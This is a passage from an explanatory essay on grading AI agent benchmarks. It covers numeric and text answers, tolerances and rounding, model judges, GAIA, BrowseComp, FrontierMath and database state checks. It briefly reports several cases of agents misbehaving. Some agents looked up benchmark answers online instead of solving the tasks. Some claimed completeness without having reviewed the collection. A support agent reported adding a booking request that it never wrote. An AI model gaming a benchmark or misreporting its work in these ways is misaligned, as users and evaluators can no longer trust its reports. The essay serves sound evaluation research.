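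Kim and colleagues' results do not separate the two effects well. Their branching tasks average 22 stops and 12 tool calls, while their linear tasks average 15 stops and 4 tool calls. OpenAI's Codex CLI, an agent running GPT-5.4, solved 30.0% of the medium branching tasks and 32.5% of the hard linear tasks, which are closer in length at 15.4 and 18.7 stops. With 150 tasks in the first group and 200 in the second, that gap is too small to mean much, and the branching tasks still needed more tool calls.

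### Whether one score can show which ingredient failed

Suppose that an agent finds the right facts with probability r, applies the right rule with probability k and does the arithmetic correctly with probability a. If these are independent and the task needs all three, then:

success rate = r × k × a

An agent could score 60% by finding the right facts 60% of the time and making no mistakes in arithmetic or specialist knowledge. Another could get the same score by getting each of the three right about 84% of the time. A better search tool would help the first agent a lot but the second only a little.

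Two systems scored almost the same on HuskyQA, although they got their facts in different ways. GPT-4o, reasoning without tools, had to remember facts such as the areas of states, and scored 26.0%. Husky, a system of much smaller models with a search engine and a code interpreter, could look such facts up, and its best version scored 25.0%.

One remedy is to label the failures, as Nath and colleagues did by having GPT-4 Turbo sort wrong answers on ToolComp into nine overlapping categories. They inspected the labels and found them reasonably accurate. However, the categories do not correspond to retrieval, arithmetic and specialist knowledge. "Hallucinated information" includes both an agent that never looked up a figure and one that looked it up but then used a different number. Better search might help the first agent but not the second. Kim and colleagues instead record separately whether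 the agent visited the required pages and whether it called the required tools.

A designer can also change one ingredient at a time and rerun the task. Shen and colleagues tested each model with and without tools. Tools raised GPT-5's score from 32.3% to 41.3% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 22.4% to 35.9%. GPT-5 therefore reached more than three quarters of the score it achieved with tools using only the question and what it had learned in training. But removing every tool takes away databases and calculations together, so the comparison cannot show which of them helped.

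Retrieval is easier to isolate, because the designer can put the facts in the question. If an agent solves 40% of the original tasks and 80% with the facts supplied, the formula above implies that it finds the right facts half the time. But supplying a fact also tells the agent which fact to use. Giving it the total areas of Texas and Washington makes the choice between total area and land area for it. That choice takes specialist knowledge, so some of the improvement is not due to retrieval. A cleaner test would supply both kinds of area and let the agent choose. For the cookbook shop, the designer could instead leave the data alone and state the overlooked fee condition in the question.

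*Multiverse Math*, a 20-example test from LangChain, which makes software for building agents, isolates the use of arithmetic tools. The agent gets tools for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and powers, all with altered results. For example, multiplying 2 by 4 gives 8.8, and adding 2 and 5 gives 8.2. The agent is instructed to use the tools and ignore what it knows about mathematics. If it answers 7 to the addition problem, it hasn't used the tool's result, whereas with ordinary arithmetic the same answer could have come from either the tool or the agent's own knowledge.

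Changing the rules creates a new ambiguity. The test's general description says the altered operations keep the distributive property, by which 2 × (3 + 4) equals 2 × 3 + 2 × 4, but the agent's instructions say they do not. The examples support the instructions. Suppose addition always adds an extra 1.2 and multiplication multiplies by an extra 1.1, as in the two results above. Working out the bracket first gives 3 + 4 = 8.2 and then 2 × 8.2 = 18.04, while multiplying out first gives 6.6 + 8.8 = 16.6. An agent that expanded the bracket out of habit would get the wrong answer even if it used the tools for every calculation.

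The test also rewards an agent for trusting a tool that contradicts its prior knowledge. Trusting the tool is correct in this invented universe, but in ordinary work an agent should report a fault if its calculator returns 8.2 for 2 + 5.

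## The case for numbers as final answers

In Multiverse Math, an answer of 8.2 instead of 7 shows that the agent used its addition tool. A name or a yes-or-no answer seldom reveals as much about the steps behind it, which is one reason to end a task with a number. Nath and colleagues had a simpler reason for using numbers in ToolComp, which is that they are easier to verify without ambiguity. The intermediate steps can still involve text. In the question about Apple's founders, the agent handles people and cities before it returns a height in metres.

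ToolComp's answers contain mostly numbers, with a significant fraction of text and some dates. Most answers are short, and Scale AI says it favoured integers and short strings because they are easy to check. The exceptions are lists, tuples and dictionaries, such as city names with their temperatures or altitudes. Nath and colleagues cared more about how an agent combines tools than about how it formats its answer, and a single number needs little formatting.

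### Few written forms and a measurable distance

A few lines of code can turn "268597", "268,597" and "268,597.0" into the same value. Number words take a little more work. *ChartAgent* (2025), a paper on an agent that answers questions about charts, converts "seven" to 7 before grading. A review of 100 examples from each dataset found that over 97% of the standardised answers were accurate. The errors came from convoluted answers, such as those with several entangled numbers.

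Names are harder to standardise than numbers. ToolComp's exact-match program only trims a text answer and converts it to lower case. One of Scale AI's example prompts asks which football team won the Super Bowl in 2016. If the key is "Denver Broncos", the program rejects "Broncos". A designer can add the nickname to the key, but has to think of the variants for every question, whereas one number parser works for the whole benchmark.

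Numbers also have a natural measure of distance. An answer of 268,600 square miles for the area of Texas is nearly right, and a program can calculate the error. Comparing the spelling of text answers doesn't show how close they are in meaning, since "Iran" and "Iraq" differ by only one letter.

An answer's distance from the correct one is useful only when the number measures a quantity. The fee numbers in DABstep are labels, so fee 64 is no closer to fee 65 than to fee 900. Years are another exception. *ChartQAPro* (2025), a benchmark of questions about charts, allows a small relative error for most numbers but requires an exact match for years, because a 5% tolerance, for example, would accept any year from about 1910 to 2110 when the correct answer is 2010.

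A program cannot always tell whether a number is a year or a quantity. The grader in *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026) treats whole numbers from 1900 to 2100 as possible years and leaves them out of numeric matching unless the key is a year, so that a stray date in the agent's reply doesn't count as its answer. But HuskyQA's answer of 1,972 square inches also falls in that range. Storing the answer's type with the key is safer.

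### Choosing a tolerance

A common way to define "close enough" combines an absolute tolerance a with a relative tolerance r. The grader accepts an answer x against a key y if:

|x − y| ≤ max(a, r|y|)

The relative part scales with the key, so the same setting can work for a town and a country. It fails near zero because when the key is 0, r|y| is also 0 and the agent's answer has to match exactly. The absolute part covers this case by taking over whenever |y| is smaller than a/r. With a = 0.01 and r = 1%, it applies to keys between −1 and 1.

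Taking the larger of the two tolerances also avoids a flaw in some simpler rules, which can accept one answer and reject a closer one. For spreadsheet cells, *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* allows a relative error of 1%, and an absolute error of 0.01 only when either the key or the answer is zero. If the key is 0.005 and the program does not round first, an answer of 0 passes while 0.0051 fails.

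The choice of r can determine whether the grader accepts an answer. The total area of Texas is 268,597 square miles, and the land area is about 2.7% less, a gap of a little over 7,000 square miles. With r = 1%, the tolerance is 2,686 square miles and the grader rejects the land figure. With r = 5%, it is 13,430 and the grader accepts it. Accepting both figures is fair if the prompt just asks for "the area of Texas". But if the prompt asks for the total area to test whether the agent can tell the two apart, a 5% tolerance is too loose because an agent that confuses them still passes.

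The tolerance has to be at least as large as the differences between acceptable answers and smaller than the gap to the nearest wrong one. That range can be narrow. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026), a study of underspecified financial questions, uses a tolerance of 5% of the key or 0.5 points, whichever is larger. Some of its questions concern investment funds that come in two plans with different figures. For one fund, the other plan's figure was 0.75 points from the key and the tolerance was 0.74. Because the margin was only 0.01 points, the study scored the plan from the label in the agent's answer instead of the number.

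*TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) has 70 tasks, each asking for one figure from an archive of scanned US Treasury publications. Each task comes with a list of plausible wrong answers, such as a misread digit, the neighbouring year or a flipped sign, and the accepted range must exclude them all. One task asks for the balance of the states' unemployment accounts on 30 June 1945. The correct answer is $6,679,298,407.45, but the 8 in the thousands is faint, and agents read it as a 6 in 16 of 30 attempts. That error is $2,000 in almost $6.7 billion. The task allows an error of one dollar, whereas a 1% tolerance would allow about $67 million in either direction and accept every wrong number the agents gave.

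The agents gave only 20 of the 303 wrong answers on the lists. Four or more agents agreed on 38 wrong numbers, and 29 of those were not on the lists. The grader still rejected those 29 because the accepted ranges were narrow. This suggests starting with the smallest tolerance that allows for legitimate variation, then checking it against the list of wrong answers. Widening the tolerance until it almost reaches the nearest known mistake would let in mistakes nobody foresaw.

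ToolComp's exact-match program allows a tolerance because online sources differ, which is not a problem when every agent reads the same archive. If the tolerance for France's GDP were only one dollar, an agent's score would mostly depend on which website it used.

Scores are comparable only if the tolerance is the same. *ChartAgent* uses the 5% tolerance customary for chart questions, and in a test of six settings from 0.1% to 15%, accuracy rose as the tolerance widened. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark from the software company Databricks with 133 questions about Treasury Bulletins, requires strict correctness to match the precision of financial work. EvalScope, a software package for running benchmarks, offers the same questions with a default tolerance of 1%, so the same set of replies could get two different OfficeQA Pro scores.

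### Rounding the answer

Having the agent round its answer also absorbs small differences. Suppose two sources put a town's population at 16,850 and 17,050. If the question asks for the nearest thousand, both give 17 thousand, and exact match is enough.

But 16,490 rounds to 16 thousand and 16,510 to 17 thousand, although they are only 20 people apart, a tenth of the gap in the first pair. If two figures differ by d, and the rounding unit u is larger than d, they round to different values with probability d/u, assuming that their position is random. With a unit of 1,000, that is 20% for a gap of 200 and 2% for a gap of 20. A larger unit makes the problem rarer but never removes it, and it also hides more real mistakes. For example, the land area and total area of Texas are both 300,000 square miles to the nearest hundred thousand.

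A tolerance also has a sharp cutoff, but it is always the same distance from the key, whereas a rounding boundary can lie right beside the key. The designer can check for this in advance. If the key is close to a boundary, as 16,490 is when rounding to the nearest thousand, the designer can change the unit or the year, or have the grader accept the neighbouring rounded value as well. Accepting neighbours guarantees that any two figures less than one unit apart match, but it also lets some figures almost two units apart match, such as 15,501 and 17,499.

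### How earlier mistakes reach the answer

A grader that checks only the final answer can detect an earlier mistake only if the mistake changes that answer. An agent asked whether Texas or Washington is larger can get both areas badly wrong and still answer correctly. If the question is instead how much larger Texas is in square miles, almost any error in either area changes the result. Probably the best argument for numeric answers in multi-step tasks is that a single comparison at the end checks several retrieved facts at once.

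Subtraction can magnify an error. If the agent should return x − y and its figure for x is off by δ, the answer is also off by δ, but relative to a smaller number:

relative error = |δ| / |x − y|

In a public example from TreasuryQA Bench, an error of about 1% in one total reversed the sign of the final answer and more than doubled its size. The agent has to add up a set of State Department appropriations for two years and report the change. The correct totals are $8,768,393.16 for 1923 and $8,741,552.24 for 1924, so the change is −$26,840.92. Seven of 30 attempts got a 1923 total that was $90,000 too low and therefore answered +$63,159.08.

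Other calculations hide errors. If an agent averages the temperatures of 20 cities with similar temperatures and gets one wrong by 10%, the average changes by about 0.5%. If the answer is the highest of the 20 temperatures, an error in one of the other 19 changes it only if that city becomes the highest. Errors can also offset each other. An agent that uses land area instead of total area for both Texas and Washington gets a figure for Texas that is 2.7% too low, but the difference between the states is only a little over 1% too low because the figure for Washington is also too low.

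Accepting answers within a tolerance reduces this sensitivity. Another TreasuryQA task asks for the percentage change in a Census Bureau account between 1979 and 1980. The 1979 subtotal in the scanned document is misprinted, at about $10,000 less than the table's rows imply. This 0.02% error changes the answer from 9.11% to 9.13%, a relative error of about 0.24%, which is twelve times as large. A relative tolerance of 1% would still accept the wrong answer, but Tambi and colleagues reject it because they accept only answers between 9.1054% and 9.1146%.

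A designer can test for this before releasing a task by changing each starting value in turn and checking that the answer changes, as with the escape-room puzzles. If the task allows a tolerance, the answer has to change by more than that tolerance. The substituted values should be realistic, such as the neighbouring year's figure or one based on another definition of area.

### Grading and training with a program

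Once the answer key and tolerance are fixed, grading costs almost nothing. Tambi and colleagues ran ten agents three times on each task, for 2,100 attempts, and the agents' model fees came to $3,218. Rerunning the grading program on all the stored replies reproduced every verdict. A model judge with the same keys passed 32 wrong answers, most of them one digit off, so numeric answers don't ensure reliable grading if a model does the comparing.

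Numeric answers shift the work from grading to writing the answer key. In TreasuryQA Bench, a program computes each key from the source documents and checks it against the table's totals. The 70 programs contain 11,339 lines of code, or about 160 lines for each number. Language models wrote the programs, and the designers reviewed every task. That effort makes much more sense for a benchmark that many developers will run than for a test that a company will use once.

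The same program can also help train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the behaviour in successful attempts more likely. A numeric grader can supply the reward, which is 1 if the answer is within the tolerance and 0 if it is not. EvalScope adapted its scoring for OfficeQA from an official file called reward.py, which suggests that the same code can be used for both benchmarking and training.

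Matching answers can also help select training tasks. *SearchArt* (2026), a paper on training search agents, has a baseline model attempt each question several times with search tools. If at least one attempt matches the reference answer, this is evidence that the question and answer are correctly paired. If none does, the question may be too hard or faulty, so it gets a stronger check. The method prioritises questions that the baseline gets right at most half the time.

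A loose tolerance does more harm in training than in a benchmark, where a false pass makes one score slightly too high. A false pass in training rewards whatever the agent did, so a 10% tolerance on the question about Japan's population would teach the agent to skip the projection.

Any grader that is a program, including a state check, makes grading cheap and rewards automatic. *E-Bench* (2026), which grades the changes an agent makes to a database, presents itself as a source of training data for this reason. Numeric answers have further advantages. They can be written in only a few ways, their distance from the correct answer is meaningful, and in well-chosen calculations they are sensitive to earlier mistakes.

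### What numbers do not solve

A number without a unit can be right or wrong depending on which unit the reader assumes. Some unit errors are easy to catch. For example, an area in square kilometres is about 2.6 times the figure in square miles, which is outside any sensible tolerance. But a long ton is 1,016 kilograms, so an agent that confuses long tons with tonnes is off by only 1.6% and passes at a tolerance of 5%.

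Percentages are hard to grade because 9.11% and 0.0911 are the same quantity. If the key is 9.11, a strict grader fails an agent that submits 0.0911. A lenient grader that also accepts the key divided by 100 would pass an agent that meant 0.0911%, which is wrong by a factor of 100. An agent can also calculate a percentage from the wrong base. For 9 of the 13 TreasuryQA tasks about a share of a total, the list of plausible wrong answers includes one with this error.

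Scale words cause a similar problem. An agent may write 118.4 million, 118,400,000 or, if the source table is in millions, just 118.4. The grader has to convert the word "million" before comparing answers, and a bare 118.4 is ambiguous. Punctuation also varies by language. "1.972" is nearly 2 in English but nearly 2,000 in German, which uses the point to separate thousands.

Rounding midway produces different answers from the same facts and formula. In the Japan task, the yearly change is −0.0051. An agent that rounds this to −0.005 before compounding it gets about 118.53 million instead of 118.41 million. This 0.1% error is within a 1% tolerance, but the answer would fail an exact match to the nearest thousand. Tambi and colleagues' programs keep full precision and round only at the end. A question can ask the agent to do the same.

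These problems are common in practice. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) used MultiHiertt, a set of questions about financial reports that comes with answer keys and an official grading program. The researchers found errors in some of the keys and faults in how the program handled signs, units and precision, so they updated the program and checked answers against the original reports. They also dropped 377 of 8,874 questions (about 4%) because, although these questions asked for a number, even the source documents did not settle the answer. In some cases the calculation was ambiguous or undefined.

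Despite the preference for numbers, ToolComp's headline scores come from a model judge, GPT-4 Turbo. Nath and colleagues explain that their final answers include several elements, lists that may or may not be sorted, and dictionaries, and that they did not want to penalise an agent for minor formatting issues. The choice affects the results a lot. With the judge, o1-preview scored 61.83%, compared with 38.92% by exact match.

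This is a stronger objection to using ToolComp as an example of the numeric rule than to the rule itself. The structured answers cause the difficulty, and a designer can avoid most of them by asking for one number computed from the list, such as the average altitude of the cities. If the list itself matters, a program can compare each labelled value within a tolerance. By using a judge, ToolComp lost much of the potential benefit of its short numeric answers. The judge's 10% tolerance would also accept the land area of Texas as its total area.

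### FrontierMath's large answers

Mathematicians faced the same difficulty when they wrote FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Mathematicians normally answer such problems with proofs, which take experts a long time to check. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a contributor to the hardest set, Tier 4, recalls that every answer had to be a single exact number of at least about 20 digits, however abstract the question. The contributor credits this constraint with making a benchmark of that scale possible.

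Longer numbers are harder to guess. There are 9 × 10¹⁹ whole numbers with 20 digits, so a random guess has practically no chance of being right. The Amazing Agent Race reduces its answers to one digit, which an agent can guess one time in ten.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a somewhat broader format. The model submits a short Python function that has 30 seconds to return the answer. The answer is often an integer or a symbolic expression, and the prompt states which type to return. Symbolic expressions can avoid rounding, so algebra software can confirm that √8 and 2√2 are equal, while the decimal 2.83 is only close to both.

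Asking for a number gives a tool-use benchmark only part of FrontierMath's protection against guessing. A mathematical answer can have 20 meaningful digits because it does not depend on measurement. Few published populations or areas have more than five or six, and a tolerance reduces the number of distinguishable answers further. With a relative tolerance of r = 5%, about 70 well-spaced guesses would cover every possible correct answer from 1,000 to 1,000,000. Such an answer is still far harder to guess than the answer to a yes-or-no question.

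Exact answers also did not ensure that FrontierMath's problems were correct, since a program can compare a 20-digit answer perfectly with a wrong key. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

The format also limits which mathematics can be tested. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* discusses a separate set of unsolved problems whose solutions a program must be able to verify. It acknowledges that this requirement favours questions that ask for a concrete object or algorithm and excludes very many important ones.

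### Tool-use benchmarks since ToolComp

Several recent benchmarks follow the numeric rule or something close to it. TreasuryQA Bench applies it most strictly: each task has a single number as its answer, and a program grades it. The best of the ten agents tested, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 64.8% of its attempts, so questions with a simple numeric answer can still be hard for current models. Its designers work for Veris AI, which built the simulated Dropbox that holds the archive.

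In *TOOLMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) turned the worked solutions of school competition problems into 12,369 small Python tools and 7,699 questions. They chose mathematics partly because a program can score the answers objectively, and partly because they wanted problems with dependent steps and more than one route to a solution. They score answers by exact match after standard clean-up. The scoring works, but strong models hardly need the tools. GPT-5 answered 99.2% of the questions correctly and called a tool on only 3.9% of them.

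*MAVEN* (2026) treats a correct final answer as insufficient. Its scientific problems involve numbers and symbols, but it also examines how reliably the agent stores, inspects and verifies intermediate results.

*E-Bench* grades an agent by comparing a database before and after the task, instead of checking a numeric answer. The agent has to find hidden data and combine several tool calls before it changes the database. The best of 11 models succeeded 73.79% of the time, averaged over three attempts. A number is a poor record of success for this kind of work, because an agent that moves a customer's delivery to another day may have nothing to calculate. The result that matters is the new entry in the database.

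## The case for short text answers

Many search tasks also end without a calculation. Someone who wants to know which paper first described a method needs a title, and someone tracing an old photograph needs the name of a place. A designer could make either answer numeric, for instance by asking for the paper's page count, but the extra step would have nothing to do with the original question. Names are also the usual answers in generated search tasks. In *DR Tulu 2*, a paper on training research agents, Chen, Faria and colleagues observe that realistic tasks are still difficult to generate beyond web questions about entities, such as people, places and organisations.

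A name can be very hard to guess, depending on how many candidates remain once the agent has read the question. An agent that knows only that the answer is a research paper has millions of titles to choose from. The question about the 2016 Super Bowl leaves 32 teams, or only two if the agent remembers who played in the game.

Names also tend to stay correct when the figures they depend on change. For example, Cleveland has the highest elevation of the birthplaces of Apple's three founders, by about 175 metres. Sources could disagree by tens of metres without affecting the answer, so the grader needs no tolerance. But as with the question of whether Texas or Washington is larger, this stability also hides mistakes. An agent that wrongly placed Steve Wozniak's birth in Green Bay would still answer Cleveland.

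### GAIA's three answer types

In *GAIA*, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) give each of their 466 questions for general AI assistants one correct answer, which is a number, a few words, or a comma-separated list of numbers and strings. They compare the design to proof of work, in which a computer has to solve a laborious puzzle whose solution is quick to check. They avoided multiple choice because an agent can more easily reach the right option through faulty reasoning.

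"GAIA: A Benchmark for General AI Assistants" prints three sample questions, all with a number in the answer. One asks for the enrolment in a clinical trial (90), and another for the difference between an ice cream's butterfat content and the US federal standard (+4.6 percentage points). The hardest starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The agent has to identify the one who appears smaller, find that person's astronaut group, and name the member of the group who spent the least time in space, excluding anyone who never flew, along with that time in minutes. The correct answer is "White; 5876".

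The number makes the answer harder to guess. The group, NASA's second, had nine astronauts, eight of whom flew. An agent that identified the group could guess the surname correctly one time in eight, but would have almost no chance of also guessing the minutes.

Mialon and colleagues had two new annotators independently answer each question to check that it had only one answer, a step ToolComp's designers do not describe. Of 623 newly written questions, 68% passed unchanged, and the researchers repaired or removed the rest. At the hardest level, only 47% passed. The writers had instructions to make every answer unambiguous, so these figures show how often people misjudge their own questions. A typical fault was citing a web page without specifying the version when the answer differed between versions. Writing and checking each question took about two hours of annotator time.

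### What GAIA's scorer does to an answer

Mialon and colleagues give the agent formatting rules along with the question. It should write numbers without commas or units, and strings without articles or abbreviations, unless the question specifies otherwise. A program then cleans up the answer and compares it with the key. Hugging Face, the company that hosts GAIA's leaderboard, publishes this program, and its code applies a different rule to each type of key:

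- If the key is a number, the program deletes dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the agent's answer, converts the rest to a number and requires exact equality. There is no tolerance.
- If the key contains a comma or semicolon, the program treats it as a list. It splits the key and the answer at those marks, requires the same number of items and compares them in order.
- Otherwise it treats the key as text. It removes spaces and punctuation from both sides, puts them in lower case and requires an exact match.

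Some invented keys and answers show the effect:

| Key | Agent's answer | After clean-up | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1200 | $1,200 | 1200 and 1200 | Pass |
| 1200 | 1,200 dollars | No readable number | Fail |
| St. Petersburg | st petersburg | "stpetersburg" on both sides | Pass |
| Saint Petersburg | St. Petersburg | "saintpetersburg" and "stpetersburg" | Fail |
| Texas, Washington | Texas; Washington | Same items, same order | Pass |
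| Texas, Washington | Washington, Texas | Same items, different order | Fail |

The number rule removes dollar signs but not euro signs. It also removes percent signs, so "1,200%" would match a key of 1200. The rule on abbreviations should prevent the "St. Petersburg" failure if both the agent and the key follow it. Questions with list answers have to specify an order, because the program, unlike ToolComp's, doesn't sort lists. The program also keeps punctuation inside list items, so a missing full stop in "St. Petersburg" makes no difference when the city is the whole answer but causes a list containing it to be marked wrong.

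The key's format matters as much as the answer's. In another example, the agent adds up a fast-food chain's sales, and the key is printed as "$89706.00". If the designers stored it that way, the dollar sign would make the program treat it as text and reduce it to "8970600". An answer of "89706" would then fail, while "897060.0", which is ten times too large, would pass. Storing the key without the dollar sign avoids the problem.

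The astronaut question has a similar problem. Its instructions require commas as thousands separators, but the printed key has no comma. With that key, the program splits "White; 5,876" into three items, compares them with the key's two, and marks the answer wrong. An agent that ignored the instruction and wrote "White; 5876" would pass.

### BrowseComp's backwards questions

OpenAI's BrowseComp, released in April 2025, contains 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find but easy to check. The writers started with a fact, such as the title of a paper, then wrote a question that gave several of its properties and asked for the fact.

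In one published example, the task is to find a 2018–2023 paper from EMNLP, a conference on language processing, whose first author did an undergraduate degree at Dartmouth College and whose fourth author did one at the University of Pennsylvania. A person who has the title can confirm all this with a few searches, but the direct way to find it is to go through thousands of papers and look up their authors.

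Working backwards guarantees that at least one answer exists, but not that it is the only one. The writer knows that this paper meets the conditions and hasn't looked at the others. If N other candidates exist, and the conditions hold independently for shares p₁, p₂ and so on of them, then:

expected number of other answers = N × p₁ × p₂ × …

Suppose there are 5,000 other papers, of which one in 200 has a first author from Dartmouth and one in 100 has a fourth author from Pennsylvania. The expected number of other answers is 0.25, so the chance that at least one exists is about 22%. Adding a condition that one paper in ten meets would cut that chance to about 2.5%. OpenAI asked writers to add conditions when they were unsure that an answer was unique, which makes a second answer less likely but cannot rule it out.

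Proving that an answer is unique requires checking every candidate, and agents are still poor at that kind of search. *MExAS* (Wolfson, 2026) tested whether agents could find every relevant answer in ten document collections covering fact-checking, programming, law and medicine. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5.5, reached an F1 score of 64.4%, which combines the share of its answers that were right with the share of right answers it found. Agents built on OpenAI's Codex rarely acknowledged that their results might be incomplete, even when they had reviewed less than half of a collection. A benchmark designer therefore can't rely on an agent's report that it found no other answer.

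GAIA's check, in which other people answer the question, also works less well for BrowseComp because its questions are so hard. People attempted 1,255 of them and gave up on 71% after two hours. They answered the other 367, and 317 of those answers (86%) matched the key. The 50 that didn't match could be mistakes by the solver, wrong keys or second valid answers. The check can't show whether the questions people gave up on have only one valid answer.

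A fixed set of documents would make it easier to check for a second answer, because the designer would have a finite number of places to look. *BrowseComp-Plus* adapts BrowseComp to use a fixed collection that people have verified, mainly to separate the quality of the search engine from the quality of the agent.

### A judge with the key in hand

BrowseComp uses a language model to compare the agent's reply with the answer key. Given the question, the reply and the key, the model extracts the final answer from the reply, explains whether it matches the key, and returns yes or no. The method is still in use. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis, includes prompts for an "equality checker", a language model that does the same job.

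A judge model that has the answer key only has to decide whether two short pieces of text mean the same thing, which a weaker model can often do. Mialon and colleagues objected in 2023 that grading by a model requires a stronger model than the one being tested. That objection is serious when the judge has no key and has to work out for itself whether an answer is right.

ToolComp's judge works similarly but has three verdicts. Nath and colleagues give it the question, the key, the agent's answer and several worked examples. They tell it to assume that the key is correct and not to work out the answer itself. The judge writes its reasoning and then chooses one verdict:

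- **Correct:** the answer has the same information as the key, in the same format.
- **Correct with bad formatting:** the information is the same, but the form differs, for example because the agent wrote a full sentence.
- **Incorrect:** the information is different, or a list is in the wrong order when the question asked for a particular one.

Correct answers with bad formatting count as successes. The worked examples use a question about the city where Alcatraz is, its temperature and the basketball teams nearby. The reference answer is San Francisco, 78 degrees and two teams. An answer with "SF", 75 degrees and the same teams is graded correct. A full sentence with 80 degrees is graded correct with bad formatting, and an answer with −15 degrees is graded incorrect. GAIA's scorer would mark all three answers wrong.

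Nath and colleagues chose not to penalise format, both because their answers are complex and because other benchmarks already test it. The extreme case in their results is Cohere's Command R+, which got 26.13% of the answers right according to the judge and 0% by exact match. Their figures don't support their claim that the top five models are the same under both methods, since OpenAI's o1-preview ranks first with the judge but sixth by exact match, behind Gemini 1.5 Pro among others. This difference may be partly because o1-preview couldn't call tools in the same way as the other models and worked from different instructions.

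The exact-match score is still informative for some uses. Nath and colleagues point out that format matters when a model's output feeds directly into other software. A program that expects "118408275" may fail if it receives a sentence containing that number.

### Aliases, translations and partial names

Those who prefer numeric answers object that a name has too many correct forms. Some are aliases, such as Leningrad for St. Petersburg. Names from other alphabets have several spellings, so Tchaikovsky can also be spelled Chaikovsky. A film can have one title in Japanese and another in English. An agent may also give only part of a name, or add words around it.

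The easiest way to handle variant spellings and names is to specify the form in the question. GAIA bans abbreviations, so the answer must be "Saint" rather than "St.", and the astronaut question asks for a surname, so the grader doesn't have to handle "Ed White" or "Edward H. White II". A question about a film can ask for the English title as it appears on a named website. Such instructions work less well when the agent doesn't know which forms exist, and they make the score depend partly on whether the agent follows them.

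The designer can also store a list of accepted forms with each key. To find forms that nobody anticipated, the designer could run several agents, read the answers that the program rejected and add the correct ones. Each addition needs care because a short form can also name something else. For example, "Petersburg" could refer to St Petersburg in Russia or to the city of Petersburg in Virginia.

A judge can recognise forms of a name that nobody listed, including translations and old names. It is less dependable with partial names. ToolComp's criteria cover text that is the same and text that is "completely different", but "Washington" as an answer to a question about Washington, D.C. falls between the two. The designer can tell the judge how much of a name is enough. Judges make other mistakes too, but they may grade names more reliably than long numbers. The wrong numbers that a judge passed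 on TreasuryQA Bench were mostly one digit off, and different people or places rarely have names that similar.

Some problems remain even when the judge compares the text perfectly. "St. Petersburg" is also a city in Florida, so an agent that found the wrong city could pass. The question can prevent this by asking for the city and the country, just as a numeric question can ask for a unit. A second valid answer is harder to deal with. If another paper fits all the conditions in a BrowseComp question, a judge that treats the answer key as correct will fail an agent that finds that paper.

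The objection about aliases is strongest when a program has to grade alone, as in training runs with a very large number of attempts. For a benchmark with a few hundred questions, good instructions and a judge can handle most variants, and the greater risk is a question with more than one correct answer.

### GAIA and BrowseComp scores in 2026

When GAIA appeared in 2023, GPT-4 with plugins answered 15% of the questions correctly, compared with 92% for people. Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard* has an entry from June 2026 at 93.36%, or about 20 wrong answers on the 300 test questions. That system scored 97.85% on the easiest level, where people had scored 93.9%. It scored 91.82% and 87.76% on the two harder levels, almost exactly the same as people.

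The system combines four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, as is typical of the top entries. Steel.dev, which tracks agent benchmarks, warns that their scores usually can't be attributed to one model. Princeton HAL's *GAIA Benchmark* lists results for single models from 2025 and earlier on the 165 public questions. The best was 64.85%, by Claude Opus 4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.24% with one agent program and 35.76% with another, so the software around a model can matter more than the choice of model. Agents may also look up public questions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan, 2025) describes agents that searched for a benchmark online instead of solving the task. Hugging Face has closed its leaderboard for GAIA's public questions as "no longer informative".

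BrowseComp scores have risen quickly too. OpenAI's Deep Research agent got about half the questions right in April 2025. In 2026, Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* page listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 84.3% as a single agent and 88.5% as a team of agents. In August, OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many models, measured 89.0% for Claude Opus 5, with a 95% confidence interval of 86.2% to 91.3%. By late November, LLM Reference, which collects published scores, ranked a single-agent result of 90.4% fourth.

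These scores also depend on the search engine. On *BrowseComp-Plus*, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with a standard keyword search and 70.1% with a better retrieval model searching the same documents.

An agent that matches 90% of BrowseComp's keys provides some evidence that many of the 50 disagreements between human solvers and the key were the solvers' mistakes, since an agent would be unlikely to match so many keys that were wrong or had several alternatives. This evidence is weaker because some of the answers have leaked onto the public web, as Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains.

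## The case for checking what the agent changed

Checking for a name or number suits tasks in which the user wants to know something. But agents also book rooms, refund orders, file tickets and edit documents, and for these tasks the agent's answer can be the wrong thing to check.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room, away from elevators and ice machines. The support agent collects the booking reference, looks up the reservation and replies that it has added the request. But the booking's list of special requests is still empty, which the guest would discover at check-in.

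Asking for a numeric answer would not expose this failure. If the agent had to report how many special requests the booking now has, it could still give the expected number without having written anything, so the grader has to check the booking itself.

### How a state check works

In τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, an agent helps a simulated customer while following a company's policy. A state check of this kind has four steps:

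1. The benchmark resets the database to a fixed starting point, so that nothing from an earlier run affects the result. In the quiet-room task, the list of special requests is empty and the guest's support ticket is open.
2. The agent talks to the customer and calls tools. Some tools only read the database, while others write to it, which means that they change a record.
3. The grader notes the state that the agent left behind, loads a fresh copy of the starting database and runs the reference actions on it. These are the tool calls that the designer recorded as a correct solution.
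4. The grader compares the two states, and the agent passes if they match.

As Microsoft points out, the agent in the quiet-room task could therefore still pass if it opened the support ticket first, skipped the guest's profile or repeated a failed lookup. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, keeps the method and, in some tasks, lets the simulated customer use tools too.

Designers also have to decide how much of the database to compare. ThinkingBox can compare hashes, which are short codes computed from all the data, so that any difference shows up. If the agent added the quiet-room request but also cancelled another guest's booking, the hashes would differ and the run would fail, whereas a script that read only the requesting guest's booking and ticket would pass the run.

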